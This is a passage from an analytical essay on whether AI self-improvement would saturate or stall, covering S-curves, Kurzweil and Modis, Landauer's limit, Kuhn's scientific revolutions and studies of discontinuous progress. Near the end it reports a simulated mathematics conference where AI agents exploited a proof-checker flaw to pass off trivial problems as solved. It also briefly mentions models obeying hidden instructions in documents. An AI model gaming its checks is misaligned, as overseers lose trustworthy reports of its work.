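| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 999 | 512,000 |
| 25 | about 34 million | 1,000 | 971,000 |

In year 5 the two processes with ceilings differ by only about 3 percent. By year 15 one has almost stopped growing, while the other is 33 times as large and still nearly doubling every year. The equation fits both equally well, and no one could use it in year 5 to determine which process was under way.

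If a quantity doubles every year, raising its ceiling a thousandfold postpones the slowdown by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply the quantity by about a thousand. So when doublings come quickly, growth can soon reach even an extremely high ceiling.

Ord uses a looser version, in which some damping term starts near zero and increases until it cancels the growth. The damping might come from running out of room for improvement, or from the difficulty of managing a larger and more complicated system. In the second case, growth could stop well short of optimal.

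### Attempts to locate the ceiling

Modis thinks he can estimate roughly how high a ceiling is. Kurzweil, whose forecasts he disputes, writes of a "knee" in exponential curves, which Modis takes to mean the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. He puts it at about 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. He argues that it can't come much later, because by 13 percent the S-curve has visibly fallen behind the exponential, or much earlier, because anything that has completed less than a tenth of its growth is as vulnerable as a seedling that a rabbit can eat. On his fitted curve, American oil production was at about 7 percent of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses. If he is right, a process that has begun to affect society seriously has at most about a fourteenfold rise ahead of it.

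The comparison with seedlings fails for one of Modis's own examples, Moore's law, which is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forty years of doubling at that rate is a millionfold increase, and Modis puts the 2012 level at about an eighth of the ceiling. The chips of the early 1970s were therefore at less than a millionth of the ceiling, yet computers already ran payrolls and had guided astronauts to the Moon. A technology's importance depends on what it can do, which has little to do with how much growth remains.

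His ceilings have also tended to be too low, even where he correctly predicted that growth would slow. He expected at most an eightfold rise in transistors per chip after 2012. Nvidia's largest processors went from about 7 billion transistors that year to 80 billion in 2022, an elevenfold rise, compared with the 32-fold rise that doubling every two years would have produced. He also thought internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online.

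World population shows the difficulty best. Modis fits one logistic curve to the years from 1900 to 2009, and it is already flattening. He fits another to the period since the time of Christ, and it rises toward 1.75 trillion people by 2700, over two hundred times the present number. The two fits differ only in the stretch of history they cover. Modis warns that the 1.75 trillion estimate could be off by 75 percent either way, but even the low end of that range is far above the first curve.

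Modis's case against Kurzweil is stronger on dates. He had sorted the turning points of cosmic and human history into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used the same data to argue for acceleration. An exponential curve fitted to them predicted a series of new milestones from about 2009 and infinite change soon after 2022. A logistic curve predicted the next milestone for about 2033. Modis (2020) reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule failed to appear, and suggests that the one in 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and related fields. The predicted infinite change did not occur either. But Modis himself judges what counts as a milestone, and he had conceded in 2012 that recent events may seem crowded together only because people remember them better.

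The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had a firmer basis for his ceiling. In *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the 1986 edition of a book from 1963, he estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude in three centuries. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Price saw that science could not grow another hundredfold, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History. At the journals' doubling times, a hundredfold increase takes between 66 and 100 years.

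Price's arithmetic is sound, and the growth rate of the number of scientists must fall before scientists outnumber people. He also suspected that the fall had already begun, but later evidence contradicts this, at least for publications. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, put the doubling time of the scientific literature at 12 years and describe its growth as virtually uninterrupted. Wagner and Kim, in *The Price of Big Science*, also find that publications still seem to be growing exponentially. Doubling every 12 years would make the literature about 28 times as large in 2021 as in 1963.

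Price's limit on growth was the number of human beings. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers depends on chips and electricity instead, so that limit no longer applies. Other limits do, but finding them requires a new analysis.

Unlike most people who make this argument, Christoph Hartmann (2023) says where growth will level off. In his forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, he thinks it will flatten once AI reaches our own level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. He argues that computing power, algorithms, training data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world all have limits, and that any one of these limits is enough to end exponential growth. His best reason for a low ceiling is that knowledge comes from contact with the world. A brilliant person who grew up in a rainforest would know its plants very well but would not suddenly discover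 quantum physics. Likewise, an AI system that has absorbed everything people have written must run experiments to learn more, and the time those experiments take limits how fast it can learn.

One reader answered that humanity did get from identifying plants to quantum physics, in small steps over many generations, but agreed that gathering new information would be hard to speed up exponentially. Hartmann's limit on experiments is therefore serious. His prediction about data has been less accurate. The best models have kept improving, partly because developers found other things to train them on, whereas he expected only small gains from the rest of the written record because models had already learned from so much of it. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in 2026, many in a form that a computer can check. These results are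 evidence against a ceiling at existing human knowledge, but they don't address the limit on experiments, because mathematics needs no laboratory.

### One technology after another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but denies that progress as a whole must. He argues that when one method (he calls it a "paradigm") reaches its limits, people switch to a new one and exponential growth continues. He gives two reasons why the pace should increase. People use the tools from one stage to build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, they invest more in improving it.

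Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. The computing speed that a thousand dollars could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law explains only the last part of this trend. Before integrated circuits there were electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and the chart runs smoothly through all the changes. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) names its successor as three-dimensional computing, in place of flat chips.

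Kurzweil's examples show that progress can continue after one technology reaches its limit. But there are only four handovers, all from a field he chose because the handovers succeeded. A successor must be physically possible and have a higher ceiling than the old technology. People must also have worked on it for years before it is needed, since new technologies usually start out worse than mature ones. By Kurzweil's dates, the transistor existed from about 1947, but the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952 still ran on vacuum tubes. There must also be demand for more of what the successor offers. Modis says that nobody now demands faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and he expects demand for computing power to run out in the same way, though companies that buy chips for AI show little sign of this so far.

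Modis replies more generally that a chain of S-curves may itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. Italy built its railways in three waves. The argument is a good warning against assuming that another S-curve will always follow the last, but it doesn't help anyone estimate where the larger curve will level off. The two fits to world population suggest how wrong such an estimate can be.

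Kurzweil's forecast for chips is now 25 years old. Doubling every year from 2001 to 2026 would have multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 34 million, and he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. Genewein and colleagues trace the actual improvement, about 1.5 times a year, back six decades. At that rate, the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 20 months and grows by a factor of about 25,000 in 25 years, less than a thousandth of what yearly doubling would have brought. Growth in transistor counts has slowed too. Hartmann cites a former head of Intel, who put the company's doubling time in 2015 at closer to two and a half years than two.

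No sixth technology took over when the fifth began to slow. AI systems in 2026 still run on silicon integrated circuits, which engineers have improved by designing them for the few operations that neural networks use most and by stacking memory chips on top of one another. The stacking is a modest version of Kurzweil's third dimension. Hardware has therefore kept improving exponentially for longer than Modis thought it could, but at a steady rate, whereas Kurzweil predicted a rising one. Progress can continue when a successor is late, but the delay undermines the claim that one always arrives in time. AI systems might find successors sooner than people do, but only if they can make the kind of breakthrough that opens up a new technology.

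The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, objects to extending Moore's law from chips to other fields. The law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it, and other fields have no such plan. Using brain signals alone, people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts extrapolated that this communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann points out that every bit took great concentration, and that removing this obstacle would require a much better understanding of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain. Rapid progress in one component is weak evidence of progress in a system that also needs other components, so cheaper computation does not guarantee that a self-improving system will do better research. But Nordmann gives no reason to expect growth to slow at any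 particular point, and a forecast of stagnation is also an extrapolation.

### Where the ceiling might lie

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, at very different heights. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments, would lose games to an opponent with a large enough advantage, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Hartmann stresses this last point, and he is right about prediction. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, a machine that measured the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely could forecast only about twenty days further ahead. But an AI system doesn't have to predict the weather to improve a training method, so chaos limits how intelligent a machine could become much less than it limits what a very intelligent machine could do.

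Resources set a lower ceiling. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow. The resources of a civilisation spreading outwards at a constant speed would grow with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential, but this ceiling is too high to constrain AI this century.

The next three ceilings apply to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of algorithm. Training data may also run short, especially for knowledge that people can't put into words, which could leave an otherwise brilliant system without certain skills. Hartmann illustrates the limit on algorithms with programs that sort lists. The big improvement came between Bubble Sort in 1956 and Quicksort in 1959, and programmers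 have found only slightly better methods since.

In the discussion below his essay, Hartmann admitted that algorithms were his weakest case, because the brain does so much with so little power. A reader added that people learn from far fewer examples than language models do, so more efficient ways of learning must exist. The reader also doubted that the brain is near any limit, since neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Hartmann replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. That would weaken the comparison of learning speeds, but it would not mean that the human brain is the best possible one.

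The lowest ceiling Ord describes is set by the starting system. The first AI might have a flaw that it passes on to its successors or cannot see past, and improvement would then stall before any of the other limits mattered. If so, intelligence explosions starting from different systems could end at different levels. Ord warns against assuming, as some writers do, that an explosion must end in something all-knowing or perfectly rational.

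A ceiling near the human level would have to come from the starting system, the data, the algorithms or the hardware. People can move all four of these limits by switching technologies, so the height of the ceiling again depends on whether successor technologies become available.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

For hardware it is possible to calculate how far off one physical limit is. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

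1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. But an operation in ordinary circuits erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, which is only a rough guess, the chip is about 240,000 times above the limit. Closing that gap would take 18 doublings of energy efficiency, or 36 years at one doubling every two years. Newer chips are somewhat more efficient, but not by enough to change this estimate much.

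The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Nobody knows how many operations per second its work is equivalent to. A common guess is 10¹⁵, and serious estimates range from a hundred times lower to a hundred times higher. On that guess, the brain uses about 35 times less energy per operation than the H100, but still nearly 7,000 times Landauer's limit, again assuming a thousand erased bits per operation. Landauer's limit would therefore allow machines to become much more efficient than both present chips and brains.

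Engineers may never get close to Landauer's limit. Ordinary transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably and send signals along wires, so silicon probably has a much lower ceiling on efficiency. But a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's figure. The limit also applies to each erased bit and doesn't cap total computation, which can grow with more power and more chips. The ceiling it implies is too far above the human level to support the claim that AI must stall near that level.

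### From acceleration to saturation

Saturation is the last of four phases on the path that Ord finds plausible, after growth at a human pace, a period of acceleration and a much faster exponential. It could come soon after the acceleration ends. Suppose human researchers double A every year, automation raises the pace steadily over two years to one doubling a month, and the ceiling is a million times the starting level. During those two years A doubles 13 times and reaches about 8,000 times its starting level. About seven months later it is halfway to the ceiling. Human researchers alone would have needed about twenty years to get that far. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the slowdown by only ten months.

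Like Ord's path, the example assumes that the percentage gain from each cycle of the loop doesn't shrink. Ord also thinks a loop could be dangerous even without lasting acceleration, since a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human research into every year.

People living through the fast exponential would get little warning of its end. At one doubling a month, A would go from 1 percent of the ceiling, where growth has barely slowed, to 50 percent in under seven months.

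## The argument from scientific revolutions and unpredictable breakthroughs

Some sceptics doubt that a self-improving system could find a successor technology when it needed one. Their view of progress draws heavily on Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science.

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that a mature science alternates between long periods of "normal science" and occasional revolutions. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which consists of theories, methods, instruments and a few admired solutions that they treat as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* likens their work to solving a crossword, because they expect each puzzle to have a solution that they can reach by familiar means.

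Sooner or later, somebody gets a result that the paradigm gave no reason to expect, which Kuhn calls an anomaly. Scientists usually ignore anomalies or explain them away. But if serious anomalies accumulate, or if one casts doubt on equipment everybody uses, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. The crisis ends in a revolution if they replace the paradigm with a rival.

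One of Kuhn's main examples is the discovery of oxygen. In the mid-eighteenth century, most chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. This theory fitted wood, which loses weight as it burns. Chemists had known for centuries that some metals gain weight when roasted, but this didn't worry them much, partly because they did not always treat weight as a measure of the quantity of matter.

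Normal science then made the problem worse. Chemists used balances more often and learned to trap the gases from their experiments, so they found more and more cases of weight gain. Because of Newton's theory of gravity, they came to believe that extra weight must mean extra matter. Some suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Others discovered that air was not the only gas and struggled to fit the new gases into the theory. By the early 1770s, according to Kuhn, there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as there were chemists working on gases.

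In 1772 Antoine Lavoisier left a sealed note with the French Academy recording his belief that burning bodies absorb part of the air. Two years later Joseph Priestley heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas that came off. He first took it for nitrous oxide and, after more tests, for ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Lavoisier also misidentified it at first, as pure air. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, and he had built a new theory of combustion around it, which Priestley never accepted.

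A standard test that worked for all the gases chemists knew about had misled both men about oxygen, which was new to them. They mixed two volumes of a gas with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Ordinary air left one volume, and every other gas they knew left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so they classed it as air. Priestley later tried four times as much nitric oxide with it, and almost nothing remained.

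Kuhn's most disputed claim is that rival paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning they lack a common measure. Scientists on the two sides disagree about which problems matter most as well as about the answers, and they have no rule for weighing one solved puzzle against another. Science can even lose explanations in a revolution. Phlogiston chemists could explain why metals resemble one another (they all contained phlogiston), and Lavoisier's followers had to give up that explanation. Kuhn nevertheless believed that science progresses through revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a new paradigm had to solve most of the puzzles that caused the crisis and keep nearly all of the old one's power to solve quantitative problems.

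The economist Giovanni Dosi, in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), suggested that technologies develop in much the same way. Engineers share a model of what they are building and a list of problems worth solving, such as raising a microprocessor's computing power and shrinking its parts. Dosi called steady improvement along such lines a technological trajectory. His idea suits AI, which is at least as much a technology as a science. Money also plays a larger role in his account than in Kuhn's, because Dosi traced technical progress to economic as well as technical causes, according to the STEPS Centre's summary of his paper.

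### The case for a stall

Applied to self-improving AI, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To become far more intelligent than people, a system needs concepts that people do not yet have.
2. Such concepts come from revolutions, and optimising an existing method does not produce them.
3. Nobody can schedule a revolution or buy one.
4. Therefore a self-improving system will use up the improvements that its paradigm allows, and then wait.

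It is not obvious that further progress needs new concepts, because a system can gain a great deal from running faster, running in more copies and making small improvements to existing methods. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each working at many times human speed, would amount to superintelligence. Running them would take a lot of chips, but no concepts beyond those needed to reach human level. So even if the rest of the argument is right, the wait for new concepts could begin either before or after AI has far surpassed people.

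The best-known version of the argument appeared in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, by the research organisation AI Impacts, sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Creating that software would mean understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. All of these need major scientific advances, which come irregularly. Allen and Greaves gave examples from brain research, such as the discovery that the adult brain can reorganise itself.

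They added that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, and called this the "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduced.

Irregular progress and the complexity brake are different claims, and only the brake predicts a slowdown. Breakthroughs could come at unpredictable times without getting harder to make, or get steadily harder while progress stays smooth. In Jones's equation, the brake corresponds to β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, and no term represents irregularity. Kuhn's history supports the view that progress is irregular, but gives much less support to the idea that each revolution is harder than the last. Allen and Greaves did not measure the brake. AI Impacts comments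 that they gave too little evidence to judge whether progress would be too slow, and that settling the question would require comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book and had cited only his 2001 essay. In reply to the point about irregular progress, he argued that individual inventions are unpredictable but broad measures such as the price of computing follow smooth curves. He compared this to a gas, which obeys precise laws as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He answered the complexity brake by pointing out that the design of the brain has to fit into the genome, which is only about 50 million bytes after its repetitions are compressed.

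The gas analogy works only when there are many small events to average over. If an average of 10,000 inventions arrive at random over some period, the actual number will typically differ from the average by about 1 percent. If the average is four, it will typically differ by half. Kurzweil's analogy is therefore a good defence of smooth trends that rest on thousands of small improvements, but a poor one if progress depends on a few revolutions. His point about the genome puts a limit on how much information the brain's design contains, but a short program can still be very hard to understand.

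Others replied that people can build intelligence without understanding it. With brain scanning in mind, Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument, and thought a scan would be useless without knowledge of how the scanned parts behave. But the claim that advanced software must wait for a science of the mind now looks weak, because developers have since made great progress by training large neural networks from scratch without any agreed theory of cognition. Genewein and colleagues mention, for example, that AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks.

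### Whether effort can hasten the unpredictable

It is plausible that nobody can schedule a scientific revolution, but that doesn't settle whether more research would make one come sooner. Someone who buys half the tickets in a raffle has a 50% chance of winning, even though nobody can predict which ticket will win.

Kuhn's own examples suggest that effort does help. In November 1895 Wilhelm Roentgen was doing routine research on cathode rays when he noticed a glowing screen that should have been dark. He announced X-rays after seven weeks of hectic work. At least one other physicist had already seen the glow without discovering anything from it, and William Crookes had been puzzling over photographic plates that had fogged for no apparent reason. Nobody could have planned the discovery, but so many people in European laboratories were using cathode-ray equipment by then that somebody was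 likely to notice before long.

The argument for a stall tends to leave out Kuhn's general point that normal science, though it does not aim at novelty, must be a "particularly effective way of inducing paradigm change". It leads scientists to build specialised instruments and form very precise expectations, and only someone who knows precisely what to expect can see that something has gone wrong. Optimisation may not supply the new concept, but it does expose the failures that lead people to look for one. An AI system that did thirty years of normal research in one year would presumably also encounter thirty years' worth of anomalies.

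Better communication may also make a crisis come sooner. Ptolemy's system, which put the Earth at the centre, had never matched the observed positions of the planets exactly, and astronomers' corrections made it more and more complicated. King Alfonso X of Castile was already joking about this in the thirteenth century, but Copernicus did not publish his alternative until 1543. Kuhn thinks astronomers were slow to recognise the trouble partly because they lacked printing and outside events kept interrupting their tradition, problems that automated researchers would not have.

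He also observes that important novelties often emerge from several laboratories at about the same time. Three chemists, for example, had claims to discovering oxygen within a few years of each other. This suggests that the state of the field matters more than any one genius, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to speed up discovery with a large automated workforce. But it also suggests that much of the extra work would be duplicated, so thirty chemists would probably not have found oxygen ten times sooner than three did.

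### An illustration with random breakthroughs

An example with invented numbers illustrates how random breakthroughs combine with a feedback loop. Suppose breakthroughs arrive at random, the first takes 10 years on average, and each one improves AI systems enough to raise research effort tenfold. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, the arrival rate grows only with the square root of effort, so ten times the effort would make breakthroughs 3.16 times as frequent if they stayed equally hard. But each breakthrough is harder than the last by a fixed factor.

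| Average wait for | Each twice as hard as the last | Each 3.16 times as hard | Each four times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First breakthrough | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second | 6.3 | 10 | 12.6 |
| Third | 4.0 | 10 | 16.0 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 10 | 20.2 |
| Fifth | 1.6 | 10 | 25.6 |
| All five | 24 | 50 | 84 |

Every breakthrough in the table is a discontinuity that nobody can schedule, but progress still accelerates in the left-hand column, keeps a steady pace in the middle one and slows down in the right-hand one. As in Jones's equation, the trend depends on whether effort grows fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. If each breakthrough makes AI systems ten times as efficient on a fixed stock of chips, r is about 1.7 in the left-hand column, 1 in the middle one and 0.8 in the right-hand one.

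Randomness makes the trend much harder to see. When the average wait is 10 years, there is an 18 percent chance that the breakthrough comes within two years and a 14 percent chance that it takes more than twenty. The second wait is longer than the first 39 percent of the time in the accelerating column, and shorter than the first 44 percent of the time in the slowing column. Seeing two breakthroughs would therefore give an observer only weak evidence about which column applies, and a long wait after a burst of progress would be little evidence that the loop had failed.

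The example depends most on the assumption that every breakthrough raises research effort. Many important discoveries would not. A new theory of superconductivity might transform the power grid without making AI systems any better at AI research. If only every other breakthrough in the left-hand column raises effort, beginning with the first, the average waits become 10, 6.3, 12.6, 8 and 16 years, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

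The square root is also a guess. If the arrival rate rose in proportion to effort, the waits would shrink from 10 years to 4 and then 1.6, even if each breakthrough were four times as hard as the last. If effort made no difference and each breakthrough were twice as hard as the last, the waits would be 10, 20 and 40 years. The claim that more effort can't bring revolutions sooner amounts to assuming this last case, and Kuhn's history gives little reason to accept it.

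Kuhn would also object to treating breakthroughs as equally likely at any moment. On his account, they become likely only after normal science has exposed enough anomalies, so even a very large research effort might have to wait some minimum time for one. The model also assumes that there is always another breakthrough to find.

### Communities of people and populations of machines

Some of the delays Kuhn found in scientific revolutions come from human training and loyalty. Scientists learn from textbooks and standard examples that commit them to a paradigm, and they spend their careers building on it. Priestley held on to phlogiston for the rest of his life. A company that found a better way to train AI could replace its automated researchers within months. It could also assign a thousand copies to an unfashionable idea without harming anyone's career.

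This would mainly speed up the part of a revolution that comes after someone has the new idea. Copies would help produce the idea itself only if they thought differently from one another. A thousand copies of Priestley would all have interpreted oxygen as dephlogisticated air, as he did. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how far copies of a single language model, perhaps each given different instructions, can gain from working together as diverse groups of people do. Developers could get more variety by training models on different data or by different methods, but that would cost more than copying.

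Easy conversion has a drawback too. Kuhn thought resistance to new ideas was useful because it stops scientists from abandoning a productive theory over every odd result. By the time anomalies overcome that resistance, they have reached the core of the theory. An automated laboratory that switched approach after every strange result might never push one approach far enough to find its flaws.

AI researchers have a fairly good common measure, which Priestley and Lavoisier lacked. If a new kind of model reaches the same test score with a third of the computation, laboratories will adopt it even if nobody can explain why it works. Incommensurability therefore seems much less of an obstacle in AI than in Kuhn's examples.

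But researchers choose their tests with existing systems in mind, as chemists did with known gases when they chose the nitric oxide test. A new approach might have an ability that no standard test measures and still do no better than the old approaches on those tests. It might also do worse at first, as new technologies often do, and an automated process that kept only what improved the score would discard it.

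### Paradigm shifts in AI research

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes by which AI might progress from human level to superintelligence: paradigm shifts, larger scale, large groups of cooperating systems, and recursive self-improvement. They expect progress along several routes at once, with gains in one helping the others.

Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm, in which developers train a large neural network, usually a transformer, to predict human-made text and other data. Developers then adjust the network in further stages, many of which reward it for completing artificial tasks. After that its internal settings stay fixed, though it can use extra computation to reason through a problem, look up information and run other programs. Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that this won't be enough for human-level AI.

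Whether it needs a revolution is less clear. They distinguish evolutions of the paradigm, such as giving systems much longer working memories or letting them keep learning after training, from true shifts, such as entirely new network designs or hardware that imitates the brain's electrical spikes. Many researchers are already working on the evolutions. The paradigm has also changed a good deal without anything like a crisis. For example, the later training stages have begun to use as much computation as the original prediction stage, sometimes more.

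The line between incremental progress and revolutions is blurry, and Kuhn's theory does little to clarify it. Kuhn (1962) accepted that revolutions can be large or small and may look revolutionary only to the specialists they affect. Astronomers, for instance, could treat X-rays as a mere addition to what they knew. If AI can advance through many small revolutions, the gaps between them may be short, and progress may look almost continuous from outside. The argument for a stall therefore holds only if further progress depends on large revolutions.

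Genewein and colleagues think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast, but they expect such shifts to come in response to hitting the current paradigm's ceiling. They suggest that developers who reach that ceiling may pursue new paradigms more intensely. This resembles Kuhn's sequence of crisis and revolution, and it means a stall would redirect effort towards the search for a successor. Genewein and colleagues add that even AI systems below human level might help with the search. A system that had used up its paradigm could therefore set all its accumulated automated researchers to look for the next one, whereas the argument for a stall assumes it would simply wait. These researchers might, however, be badly suited to the task.

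They name several obstacles. Large neural networks trained by the usual methods may prove inadequate. Some known faults, such as confidently stating falsehoods or obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document, may come from training on huge ready-made collections of data. These faults have become less severe in newer models, but nobody knows whether that will continue. Research may also get harder as the field matures, which is the complexity brake again.

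Two of the obstacles they discuss bear directly on whether an AI system could bring about a revolution itself. People may not be able to evaluate systems more capable than themselves, and systems trained on human ideas may be unable to get beyond those ideas.

### Systems trained inside a paradigm

Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AI systems will have difficulty getting beyond human ideas. Today's systems learn mainly from human writing, which is already divided into human concepts. They are very good at recombining these concepts but may be much worse at forming new ones from direct contact with the world, as people did over thousands of years. Lerchner goes further and argues that computation cannot discover fundamentally new concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to physical reality. That philosophical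 position is contested, but the practical concern about forming new concepts doesn't depend on it.

They illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment in which a modern system is trained on as much text as today's systems get, but the text contains only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the system could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

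This is probably right, but it sets a standard that no person could meet either. Physicists spent the more than two centuries between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity making new measurements and inventing new mathematics. A fairer test would give the system telescopes and a laboratory and ask only for the next step. The thought experiment is better evidence that discovery takes more than reasoning than that machines can't do it.

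Some of Kuhn's evidence suggests that training on one set of ideas does slow the recognition of others. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave people brief looks at playing cards, a few of which had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. At first, nearly everyone confidently took the odd cards for normal ones. Even when they saw the cards for forty times as long as people needed on average to recognise normal ones, they got more than a tenth of the odd ones wrong.

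Experts do the same with real discoveries. Physicists and chemists bombarded uranium for almost five years before they understood that its atoms were splitting, partly because they tested for the heavy elements they expected to find. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified barium, a much lighter element, they wrote that as chemists they should accept the result but that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to contradict all previous experience.

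An AI system could do worse than the chemists did. It is trained to predict what people have written, and almost everything written before 1939 implied that uranium did not split. Its internal settings stay fixed after training, so even if it could reason about the odd result during one task, it would keep its old expectations until developers retrained it. But a system trained to predict can also calculate exactly how improbable an observation was under its predictions, so it might flag anomalies that a tired chemist would overlook. It would still be difficult to decide which of thousands of flagged anomalies deserves a new theory. We need evidence, rather than analogies with chemists, to determine whether AI systems have made conceptual discoveries.

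New concepts also have to be tested in the world, so Hartmann's limit on experiments applies here too. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if progress in AI depended on such concepts, the self-improvement loop might run no faster than experimental science. Ideas about training methods are easier to test because the experiments run on computers, though large experiments still take time.

The evaluation problem would remain even for a purely digital loop. A self-improving system needs a way to tell whether a change is an improvement, and that test must stay reliable as the system surpasses the people who designed it. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though several agents objected and tried to alert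 the organisers. The checker recorded solutions to problems that nobody had solved. A laboratory could mistake cheating for a breakthrough if it relied on such a checker, or miss a real breakthrough if it relied on familiar tests.

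## Whether science and AI have advanced by leaps or by accumulation

A premise of the breakthrough argument is that important progress comes in rare leaps. Researchers have tried to test this partly historical claim, first on technology and science in general and more recently on AI.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The broadest test is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the organisation extended until 2020. Its researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They studied 21 areas in detail and tracked 38 measures of progress, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day.

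AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new machine that raises it to 800 has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least a hundred years as large.

Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump, but only ten events produced a large one that clearly broke with an established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead in the energy released per unit of weight. Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, these counts are roughly an upper limit on how common jumps are. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps made up only about 14 percent of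 the progress in an average trend.

Whether progress looks sudden depends heavily on the measure. Of 16 measures that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a large jump, but none of the six measures closer to a product's purpose did. Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, and penicillin brought no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. A self-improvement loop depends on how much useful research AI systems can do, which is more like a product's purpose than a single feature. That amount may therefore rise fairly smoothly even if particular skills appear suddenly.

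*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that draws on this study, describes two situations in which a whole technology can advance suddenly. In the first, few people are working on a problem, so a small group can make several advances quickly, as the Wright brothers did. In the second, nothing works until every part is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. Guns fitted neither description. They were at first worse than crossbows in some ways and improved through many separate inventions. AI research no longer lacks people or money, so a sudden leap would probably need some threshold like that of the chain reaction. The essay acknowledges that arguments about whether intelligence has such a threshold are hard to judge.

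### Whether science has become less disruptive

Records of speed and size may miss the conceptual changes Kuhn studied, but citations offer another way to look for them. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers had become less disruptive since 1945, and patents since 1980.

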